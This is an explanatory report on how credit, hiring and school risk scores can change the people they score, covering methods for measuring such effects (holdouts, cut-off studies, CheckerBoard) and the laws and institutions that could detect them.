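Halving the effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so averaging over people whom the score doesn't affect requires a much larger sample. If only a third of borrowers have derogatory marks and nobody else is harmed, the average rise is about 1.1 points. With the same 20% default rate throughout, a lender that analysed everyone together would need 22,500 people in each arm. If it knew in advance to look at borrowers with marks, it could enrol 7,500 in each arm and analyse the 2,500 who had them.

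Effects on small groups are still hard to measure. To include 2,500 members of a group that makes up 2% of borrowers in each arm, the lender would have to enrol 125,000 people per arm. With only 400 group members in each arm, it could reliably detect only a rise of 8 points or more, so a finding of "no significant effect" would be little evidence against smaller harms.

Randomising whole branches requires even more people, because customers of the same branch tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of people per branch and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 people per branch and a correlation of only 0.02, the sample size almost doubles.

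A trial takes years longer when the effect is slow to appear. A lender that can enrol 100 suitable borrowers a month in each arm needs 25 months to reach 2,500 per arm. If it measures default over two years, it gets its answer more than four years after starting, and by then it may have replaced the model. In Peru, total lending to borrowers didn't fall until the second year after a downgrade, so a one-year trial would have missed the effect however many people it included.

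### People just above and below a cut-off

An organisation that never ran a holdout may still have a natural experiment in its records. Without withholding anything from anyone for the research, it can compare people just above and below a cut-off, as Duarte and Fonseca did with the 14-day inquiry rule. The comparison requires exact scores, a cut-off that people followed in practice, and many people close to it.

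The comparison measures the decision's effect on people near the cut-off. It can't show the effect on someone far below it, or how the score has changed the whole population, because people on both sides are subject to the same scoring system. It also fails if people can raise their own scores past the cut-off, as borrowers did in the earlier example, where the cut-off was 700. An unusually large number of people just above the cut-off is a sign that this may have happened.

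### The Wisconsin dropout score

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used a cut-off to study one of the early warning systems that schools use to find pupils who need help to graduate. By 2015, just over half of American public schools in a federal survey had such a system, but there was little evidence that the systems worked. In a 2014 trial by the US Department of Education, about half of 73 schools were randomly assigned to adopt one. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or pupils with low grades.

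Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year it used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, including test scores, family income and the size of the school, to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating on time. Schools also saw a risk label, which counsellors mainly used to decide which pupils entering high school to look at first. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues had predictions and outcomes for about 215,000 pupils.

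| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | About 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | About 6% | 83% |
| High risk | About 11% | Under 70% |

The scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating but ranked pupils in roughly the right order, with an AUC of 0.80. They were more accurate for non-white pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 35% and non-white pupils around 60%. Even so, a school that helped the lowest scorers first would have reached white pupils before non-white pupils at equal risk.

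The researchers tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just above and below the state's cutoff for the high-risk label. A pupil got that label if their score plus a margin of about 3 points was below 78.5%. Pupils on either side of the cutoff were almost identical, but schools were supposed to look first at those below it. The comparison covered 1,888 pupils within one point of the cutoff, in districts that logged into the system at least once a year. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. Moving from the low-risk to the moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

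The study is too imprecise to show that the system changed little. Its data are compatible with no effect, a 4.8-point rise, or a rise twice that size. Even a 4.8-point rise would be a large success, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Given the width of the interval, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was close to 10 points.

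If the labels did achieve little, it may be because schools had no clear next step. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what help pupils received. So even if graduation had clearly risen, researchers couldn't have known whether tutoring, counselling or something else had caused it.

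The study's other main finding is that Wisconsin may not have needed individual scores. The researchers trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on the pupil's surroundings, such as the school's budget and the district's typical income. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61% of those picked by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the surroundings-only model. Dropouts were so concentrated that five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of them.

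Perdomo, Britton and colleagues argue that help which adds 5 percentage points to a pupil's chance of graduating would do as much good in either group, because both have plenty of room to improve. This assumes that the help adds the same amount for everyone. If it instead kept one in eight would-be dropouts in school until they graduated, helping 100 pupils chosen by the full model would produce about 4.9 extra graduates, compared with 4 for the simpler model. The simpler model also misses struggling pupils in good schools, but it needs much less personal data and points to remedies for a whole school, such as smaller classes.

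Graduation rates also don't measure how a label affects pupils' views of themselves. Kennise Perry, a former pupil quoted in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), objected that listing children as high risk labels them without giving them a chance. Detecting that kind of harm would require surveying pupils on both sides of the high-risk cutoff.

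### Accepting some low scorers at random

Suppose a model predicts that 30% of freelancers will default, but the true rate is 10%. A lender that always refuses freelancers can't discover this mistake by comparing people on either side of its cut-off. It could discover it by approving a few freelancers at random.

This takes far fewer people than the holdout described above, because the error is so large. Of 100 freelancers, the lender expects 30 to default. If only about 10 do, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The cost is modest too. Suppose a default costs three times what the lender earns on a repaid loan. If 30 freelancers default, as the model predicted, the 100 loans lose as much as 20 repaid loans would earn. If only 10 default, the loans earn as much as 60 repaid loans would, and the lender has found a new group of customers.

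A lender that randomly approves some applicants it would normally refuse has to offer them ordinary terms, since a very high interest rate could itself cause defaults. When it retrains its model, it must give these applicants extra weight. If it approved 2% of the people it would normally refuse, each one should count as 50. By tracking the people it still refused, the lender can also learn whether a refusal damages their finances.

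The main objection is that a loan can hurt a borrower who can't repay it, so small loans are a better place to start than mortgages. Hiring is harder, because an employer that takes on an unsuitable person may have to keep them for a long time. The employer could invite some low scorers to interview instead, but this would only test whether the score matches the interviewers' judgments.

### A second measure that nobody has reason to game

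When people know that a score matters, a separate measure with no consequences can help distinguish improvement from gaming. For example, a state that judges schools by its own test gives teachers a reason to drill pupils on its usual questions. The National Assessment of Educational Progress gives a different test to samples of American pupils and doesn't report individual results, so teachers have much less reason to coach pupils for it. If a state's results rise by 10 points on its own test but by only 3 on a comparable test with no consequences, most of the gain on the state's test probably doesn't reflect a general improvement in learning.

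The gap is an imprecise measure of gaming because the tests may cover different topics, and pupils may not try hard when nothing depends on the result. Low effort matters little when researchers compare changes over time, unless the level of effort also changes. The audit test also stops being useful if officials start rewarding schools for their results on it.

Other scorers could do the same. An employer could give a random sample of new staff a practical task and keep the results from their managers. A freelancing platform could pay reviewers to judge a sample of finished work without telling them the price or the worker's rating. Their judgments would show whether a worker earned a high rating through skill or by charging very little.

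### People who stop applying

The employer whose bias audit improved would have seen the problem by counting applicants, since the second group had shrunk from 100 to 60. A scorer can record how many people open an application, where they give up, and whether they come back after a rejection. The scorer also needs some information about who these people are, but many applicants don't give it. In the pymetrics data, for example, many didn't give their race.

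Applications may fall simply because a rival is hiring. Randomly varying the application process can help identify the cause. Avery and colleagues did this and found that recorded interviews deterred many more applicants than live ones. But no employer's records include people who heard about the scoring and never opened the form. Counting them requires a survey of people who could have applied, just as counting discouraged borrowers requires data from outside a lender's files.

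### Following one person across institutions

Some harm appears only when researchers combine records. In the pymetrics data, systemic rejection showed up only across employers, and Burke and colleagues needed full credit files to see that credit-builder loans had led some customers to miss payments on other loans.

Linked records can also show effects on other parts of life, such as whether a refused tenant later loses a job. Governments already hold some of the necessary data. For example, the German employment records that Rodemann and colleagues used cover 1975 to 2017 in more than 60 million rows.

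Linking records doesn't by itself show cause. Someone whom ten employers reject may be unlucky, badly matched to the jobs, or the victim of one faulty score. Linking works best with a holdout or a cut-off. It also creates a privacy risk, because a file that lets researchers follow rejections from one institution to another could let an employer do the same. An independent body could hold the linked data and release only totals, though that would make it harder for individuals to find and correct errors.

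### Algorithms that detect shifts caused by a model

A lender that sees its applicants changing may want to know whether its own model is causing the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm, CheckerBoard, to find out. It temporarily replaces the model with an arbitrary rule and reverses that rule at regular intervals.

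For example, one month a lender might approve all applicants with below-average incomes and refuse everyone else, then do the opposite the next month. If approvals attract more applicants of the same kind, low-income applications will grow in the first month and high-income applications in the second. A recession wouldn't explain this pattern, because its effects wouldn't reverse each time the lender switched.

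In simulations, CheckerBoard usually detected strong effects, often missed weak ones, and raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs without any effect. A standard monitor that checks for rising errors missed the shift in every scenario because the model's errors didn't increase. Another monitor that checks incoming cases often detected a shift, but it can't show whether the model caused it.

CheckerBoard's serious practical drawback is that it has to make deliberately wrong decisions about real people. When the researchers paired it with a model that was itself changing the population, detection was already worse once that model handled a quarter of the cases. CheckerBoard also has to run before the population stabilizes, because after that there is no further shift to detect. The researchers tested it only on simulated data and on real datasets with an artificial effect added. It did well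 on loan data but failed on credit card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. For lending, alternating between two slightly different cut-offs would be more reasonable, though the effect would be smaller and harder to detect.

Another method, called predicting from predictions, doesn't require wrong decisions. Researchers check whether a score still helps predict people's outcomes after they account for the facts that went into it. If it does, the score itself may have had an effect. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues tried this in Wisconsin too, and again couldn't rule out that the system had no effect. A score's influence is hard to separate from that of the facts it summarises.

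### The strength and impact matrix

No organisation will use all these methods on every model. Fybish and Susnjak's Performative Strength vs. Impact Matrix is a way to set priorities. Strength is how much using a model changes the data on which its owner later trains or tests it. Impact is how serious the consequences of that change are. A hurricane forecast may save many lives, but its impact in this sense is low because it doesn't alter the hurricane. The matrix has nine cells, each with an example.

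| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low strength | Earthquake aftershocks | Shop stock | One-off market exploit |
| Medium strength | Music recommendations | Online shopping recommendations | Bail decisions |
| High strength | Computer game characters | Surge pricing | Credit scores |

Fybish and Susnjak group the cells into three zones. Ordinary monitoring is enough where strength is low and impact is low or medium. Automatic retraining is acceptable where impact is low but strength is higher. Wherever impact is high, people should oversee and redesign the model instead of relying on automatic retraining. The zones don't cover two of the nine cells, online shopping recommendations and surge pricing.

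The matrix is useful for starting a discussion before a model is in use, and its requirement for human oversight where impact is high seems right, but it doesn't measure anything. Fybish and Susnjak say that placing a model is subjective, and to place it correctly an organisation would already need to know how strongly the model affects people. They rate bail scores as medium strength because a judge makes the final decision, whereas the Dane County trial measured how much the judge's decisions changed. Wisconsin's system was meant to have a strong effect, but after nearly a decade of data nobody could say whether it had any. A single cell also can't represent a score that harms some people and doesn't affect others, as Duarte and Fonseca found with credit.

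The matrix is better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which are safe. A high-impact model is worth testing with a holdout or a cut-off study even if its owner believes its strength is low.

### The cost and ethics of holding people out

Fybish and Susnjak warn that holdouts raise serious ethical concerns, especially in medicine, because some people go without a prediction that might have helped them. But Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues argue in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022) that it is often unethical not to hold people out.

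Their main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks itself, so doctors can use a score to decide who should take it. If a hospital retrains the score on women who took aspirin because of it, the new model will underestimate their risk, like the readmission model described earlier. To avoid this, the hospital could give a random group the best usual care without calculating their scores, and train the next model on them. It couldn't just use women who were scored but not treated, because their doctors may have had reasons for not treating them.

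Women held out from scoring are somewhat more likely to develop pre-eclampsia, but without a holdout, everyone's scores would gradually become less accurate. In a simulation, two methods estimated the best holdout size at 10,271 and 13,313 women. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so a hospital doesn't need to get the size exactly right. Under common conditions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large would need a holdout only about twice as large.

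This argument assumes that the score helps patients and that a more accurate score helps them more. But a score can do harm, for example by leading doctors to withdraw useful treatment, and then the held-out patients are better off. Someone has to find out whether the score helps or harms, and until then it isn't clear that being held out is a disadvantage.

A holdout used only to measure an effect can be smaller. Comparing about 1,250 held-out people with a very large group of scored borrowers is as precise as comparing two groups of 2,500, because the large group adds almost no chance variation. For a lender with 500,000 borrowers, that means holding out one in 400. The lender can choose a new group for each trial so that the same people don't always bear the risk, and decide in advance when to stop if one group does much worse.

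Consent is harder to arrange. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method requires that arrested people not know whether the judge saw their score, since knowing could change their behaviour. A court can announce the experiment without telling people which group they are in, but someone under arrest can't easily go elsewhere to avoid it. Where withholding a score seems unacceptable, an organisation can introduce it branch by branch in random order. Every branch eventually uses the score, but the comparison ends when the last one starts, so it may miss harm that takes years to appear.

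The organisation that would have to pay for a trial may also be reluctant to see the result. A lender whose score passes its usual checks could spend four years and a lot of money to learn that the score causes some borrowers to default.

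## Which laws and institutions could catch the drift

If an organisation would rather not know how its score affects people, it may take a law to make it find out, or an outsider with the data to check. Many rules cover scoring, but most lead an official or a judge to examine either the scoring tool or a single decision about one person. A slowly rising default rate or a shrinking pool of applicants shows up only when someone follows the scored population for years, which few rules require.

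### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk". One ban, in force since February 2025, covers social scoring. It applies when a system evaluates people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

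The ban doesn't cover a lender that scores applicants on their repayment history, because old debts are relevant to new ones. It might cover a landlord who turned people away because of their behaviour on a dating site. To apply the ban, an official compares where the data came from with where the score was used. Nobody has to measure the harm, so the ban could be a practical way to stop a score from spreading into new areas of life. But it doesn't help when a credit score is used only for lending and makes borrowers default.

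The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that grade students, screen job applicants, manage workers, decide on public benefits, assess creditworthiness, or price life and health insurance, but not car insurance. The Act mentions feedback loops in two places. Developers must examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a system continues to learn after release, they must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.

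These passages fit the police patrols that went wherever earlier patrols had found crime. They fit the lender that kept retraining its model less well, because its accurate predictions aren't obviously biased. A lender that installs a new version every January could also argue that its system doesn't continue to learn, though the duty to examine the training data would still apply.

Developers must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. This is the most promising part of the Act for catching drift, because a regulator could use it to ask a hiring vendor how often its models reject the same person. But the monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and none of those concerns how people change. Employers may also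 delete a system's logs after six months unless another law requires them to be kept longer, whereas Pymetrics reused applicants' game results for almost twice that time.

Some users must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using credit scores or life and health insurance scores, but not ordinary private employers. These users must forecast who might be harmed and how, and update the assessment if the facts change. They don't have to compare scored people with anyone else.

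None of these high-risk duties applies to hiring or credit scores yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by a Slovenian regulator, duties for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already have safety rules start on 2 August 2028. National Law Review (2026) lists medical devices among these products, so the later date would apply to some of the models hospitals use. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts the delays at 16 and 12 months and adds that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. Most systems in use before the new dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Whether routine retraining counts as such a change could matter a lot for credit scores.

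### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives Europeans some rights over individual scores. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Credit bureaus used to argue that they only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a woman who had been refused a loan and asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, how it calculated her score. SCHUFA declined to give details, citing trade secrecy. Under the ruling, such a decision needs a specific legal basis, and in most cases the person can demand human review. The same reasoning may apply to a hiring vendor whose clients hardly ever look at the applicants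 it rates lowest.

In February 2025 the court went further in a case about a phone company that had refused a contract to an Austrian customer. It ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the scorer used their data, and that a bare formula isn't enough. It suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Explaining and reviewing individual refusals helps someone whose record contains a mistake or whose score makes no sense. It does less for a freelancer refused a loan because the model overestimates the risk of all freelancers. The freelancer may learn that their occupation counted against them, but neither they nor the reviewer can see whether other refused freelancers would have repaid.

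### American credit law and the Eightfold case

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 also focuses on individual files. It covers companies that compile information about people for use in lending, insurance or hiring. People have the right to see, dispute and correct their reports, as JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* points out, and anyone who turns a person down because of a report must tell them so.

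A class action filed in January 2026, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, could extend these rights to job applicants. Eightfold's software assesses applicants for large companies and labels some of them "team player" or "introvert" before any human sees the application, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that its "Match Score" is a consumer report, so Eightfold should have disclosed it and given them a way to correct it. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* notes that the law's definition of a consumer report includes communications about a person's character as well as their credit.

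Eightfold denies collecting data from social media. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it asked a federal court in April 2026 to dismiss the case, saying that it sells software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that the suit stretches an old law to settle a matter for legislators. The question was still open in October, when Mills (2026) described the case in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

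Even if the plaintiffs win, the result will mostly help applicants as individuals. An applicant could correct a wrong job title but not a bad session on an assessment game, because that isn't an error in the record. Applicants who see their own scores still won't know how everyone else did.

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must also periodically revalidate a scoring system and adjust it to maintain its predictive ability if it is to count as statistically sound. But a self-fulfilling score can easily pass this kind of check.

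Guidance for bank examiners has a similar gap. In 2011 American regulators defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on "incorrect or misused" model outputs. A score that correctly predicts the defaults it causes, and that the bank uses as intended, is neither incorrect nor misused. On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes a sentence excluding generative and agentic AI. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, general risk management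 rules still apply to those models, and the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

Examiners could still find a lot if they looked, because they have access to the models and loan records of many banks, which no applicant or journalist has.

### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is one of the few laws that require regular measurement of how a hiring tool affects different groups of people. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have it tested by an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates ten business days' notice before using it.

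For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that scores above the median for the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest one. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. The employer must publish this ratio but can keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

Using the median makes this a poor measure of change over time. If all 200 people learn what the model rewards and everyone's score rises by 15 points, the median also rises by 15 and the ratio is still 0.67. The audit would look the same even if the scores had become worthless as a guide to ability. It also doesn't cover age or disability. Bommasani and colleagues interpret the city's rules to mean that auditors should merge data from different positions and even different employers, which can hide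 serious disparities in a particular position or at a particular employer.

The published summaries include the number of applicants in each group, which is useful for detecting drift, although nobody seems to have included it for that purpose. Someone who saved the summaries every year could notice if women had stopped applying, although their number might also fall because the employer had fewer jobs to fill.

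In December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. Mills reports that the city has been opening its own investigations since January 2026 and has issued its first real fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 1971 American employers have risked liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough reason. Plaintiffs don't have to prove intent to discriminate. The four-fifths rule comes from government guidelines on this doctrine. The doctrine matters for drift because it gives employers a reason to count results across many people, even when no single decision looks wrong.

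The federal government now opposes disparate-impact liability. An April 2025 executive order made it policy to eliminate it as far as possible, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The department said that plaintiffs must show that a specific practice caused the unequal results and identify an equally effective alternative that would produce less unequal results.

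That second requirement would be very hard for an outsider to meet. Bommasani and colleagues had records of more than four million applications and still could not tell whether pymetrics had a less discriminatory alternative available, while a rejected applicant starts with the record of only one rejection.

Workers can still sue despite the DOJ opinion, which is not a court ruling, as *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) explains. In September, attorneys general from 14 states declared the disparate impact doctrine valid and enforceable. But the opinion may make employers less willing to test their tools for disparities. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) says the opinion complicates the decision to test, since a company that finds a disparity must then decide what to do about it.

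Credit rules have changed more. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on credit discrimination, removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), argues that the Act contains no language about effects and that earlier regulators had inferred the doctrine from congressional reports. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. Before the change took effect on 21 July, the bureau had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

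The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are suing to overturn the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend it while the case proceeds, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Until the court decides, a federal credit regulator has less reason than before to compare how lending models treat different groups.

### Suing the vendor

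*Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, tests whether a company that sells screening software is liable when the software discriminates. Workday's customers are the employers, so the company first argued that it wasn't the right defendant. In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, as the law firm Seyfarth reports, but it let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue an age discrimination claim together.

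The latest major ruling, by Judge Rita Lin on 22 June 2026, mostly favoured the applicants. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law could not cover people outside the state applying for jobs outside the state. Lin disagreed because the applicants allege that Workday designs and runs its screening from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that under this reading Workday is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

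Lin also kept a claim that the software screens people out based on signs of ill health, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. At this stage the judge decides only whether the allegations would be unlawful if true, not whether Workday discriminated. Workday says the claims are false and that its technology looks only at job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

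A lawsuit against a vendor could reveal more than a lawsuit against an employer, because the plaintiffs can demand records covering many employers, similar to the data Bommasani and colleagues had. But parties often keep such records confidential, and the judge has to decide whether there was discrimination by race, age, sex or disability. A person whom every model rejects for some other reason has no claim of this kind.

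Claims Journal reports that there have been few lawsuits over hiring software, and that experts say this is partly because applicants don't know that employers use it. Courts may therefore examine only a small and unrepresentative part of the harm.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI law comes closer to requiring checks on a whole population. As passed, it made organisations that use AI for important decisions review each system every year for discrimination and report any they found to the state's attorney general. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 amid a long dispute over rewriting it, so it shows what a state could require more than what companies must do now. The reviews also covered only discrimination, so a score that harmed all poor borrowers equally could have passed.

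California regulates automated decisions through several sets of rules. Since October 2025, employers there have had to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, which is long enough to study effects that take more than the EU's six months to appear. From January 2027, state privacy rules will require businesses that replace human judgement with an automated system in decisions about jobs, loans and housing to notify people and, in some cases, let them opt out. People who opt out would form an unscored group, but not a random one, because those who expect a bad score have more reason to opt out.

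In August 2026 the legislature also passed SB 947, which would stop employers from firing or disciplining anyone based only on a system's output. A person would have to check the decision against other evidence, such as the employee's work. At the start of October, Mills listed the bill as awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. The bill concerns individual decisions, so a manager could confirm 100 dismissals one at a time without noticing a pattern in them.

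### Regulators and statistical agencies

In credit, much of the data needed to study a whole population already exists. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has an anonymised 5% sample of American credit files, which researchers can follow from quarter to quarter. The bank could use natural experiments like the 14-day inquiry rule to estimate how many defaults the scores themselves cause. This would not require a new law, and lenders would not have to withhold any scores.

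Hiring has nothing comparable. The EEOC collects yearly counts of staff by race and sex from companies with at least 100 employees, but nobody can use these totals to follow an applicant from one company to the next. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records.

If privacy rules prevent linking, Bommasani and colleagues suggest watching the length of job searches in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. This would be cheap but imprecise, because searches also get longer in a recession and the survey doesn't record who was scored. Adding a few questions about automated assessments would help, though many people couldn't answer them.

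### Researchers and the pymetrics agreement

The best data on hiring scores is available because one vendor, Pymetrics, agreed to share it, and Bommasani and colleagues publish the contract. Pymetrics could not veto the results, but it had 30 days to review each paper before publication and could remove only confidential company information. It could ask for up to 30 more days if the paper contained something patentable. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the paper describe its efforts.

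Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The researchers could not pass the data on, and once the agreement ended they had to stop using it and delete it within 24 hours. Their access ended on 31 December 2025, so another team can check the calculations only if the vendor agrees to share the records again.

Agreements that let researchers publish freely are of little use if vendors won't sign them. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they ask legislators to consider making access compulsory.

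The EU's Digital Services Act lets independent researchers approved by a national regulator demand data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks such as threats to fundamental rights. The researchers must disclose who funds them and publish their results free of charge. LinkedIn is big enough to be covered. A vendor like pymetrics, with 3.4 million applicants worldwide in four years, would be far too small, even though it screened for some of the largest employers. A threshold for scoring vendors would have to count something other than users, such as the number of decisions they influence.

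### Scored people acting together

Applicants and workers can also pool what they know. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to explain some of their automated decisions to drivers, who had brought the case with a union's support. Data from several hundred drivers could show whether ratings or pay had changed for everyone, which is hard to tell from one driver's data.

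Refused borrowers have information that the lender lacks. If 200 freelancers refused by one lender shared their repayment records on loans from other lenders, they could show that it had misjudged freelancers. The sample would be biased, since people who defaulted are less likely to volunteer, and the other lenders may have charged different rates. Their records would still be a good reason to demand a proper test.

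The EU's Platform Work Directive gives workers a more formal role. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how decisions made or supported by automated systems affect the people who work through the platform, including their working conditions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. Of all the rules here, it comes closest to requiring regular review of a whole scored population. How well it works will depend on what platforms choose to measure, because the directive doesn't require a comparison group. It also covers only platform work, and job applicants have no equivalent body to represent them.

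### The industry's objections

Vendors object that outside scrutiny would expose trade secrets. This is a fair objection to publishing a model, but most of these effects are visible in outcomes, which a vendor can report without revealing how it scored anyone. For example, it can report how many people applied ten times and were rejected every time. When someone does need the model, the EU court's 2025 ruling offers a compromise in which the company gives the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

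The privacy objection is stronger, because linking records carries risks and the race data needed for a bias audit is itself sensitive. The pymetrics agreement required anonymised data, encryption and a log of everyone with access. Its deletion rule also protected applicants, but it made the study harder to check. A public body that kept the records and ran other people's analyses on them would avoid that trade-off, if people trusted it.

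The cost of compliance depends on what the law requires. Counting systemic rejections is cheap for a vendor that already gives each applicant an ID. If the work cost $50,000 (an invented figure) and pymetrics' 156 clients split it equally, each would have paid about $320. A randomised trial costs more and takes years, so it makes sense to require one only for scores that affect very many people or do serious harm.

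Companies also say that disclosure makes gaming easier, and it can if they publish the formula for features that are easy to fake. But publishing the share of people a model always rejects wouldn't show applicants how to pass. The Justice Department's complaint about pressure to favour racial groups doesn't apply to counting the defaults a score causes, because that doesn't require knowing the borrowers' race.

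### What no present rule would reveal

Several of the effects described earlier could continue for years under all of these rules, even if every company obeyed them.

| Effect | Closest existing rule | Why the rule would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A score causes some of the defaults it predicts | Regulation B's revalidation | The extra defaults can make the score look more predictive |
| A lender always refuses people who would have repaid | The European right to contest a score | Nobody records how refused people would have done |
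| One vendor's models reject the same person everywhere | New York City's audits | Auditors count results by group, not by person |
| People hear about a score and never apply | Applicant numbers in the city's audit summaries | The numbers don't show who stayed away or why |
| Low scores raise a person's costs for credit, insurance and rent together | The EU's ban on social scoring | Officials judge each use separately, and the US has no similar federal ban |
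| Applicants hide their intuition or put less effort into their work | None | No rule requires a comparison with people whom a human judges |

The first and third would be the easiest to detect, since a central bank and a hiring vendor already hold suitable records and would only have to analyse them. Refused borrowers are harder to study, because a regulator would have to make lenders approve some of them at random.

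The last effect may be the hardest to detect. If every large employer scores applications with AI and every applicant writes to suit it, no unscored group is left for comparison. Nobody has a reason to complain, since each applicant is doing what seems sensible. A regulator that started collecting data at that point would have no record of how people applied before.
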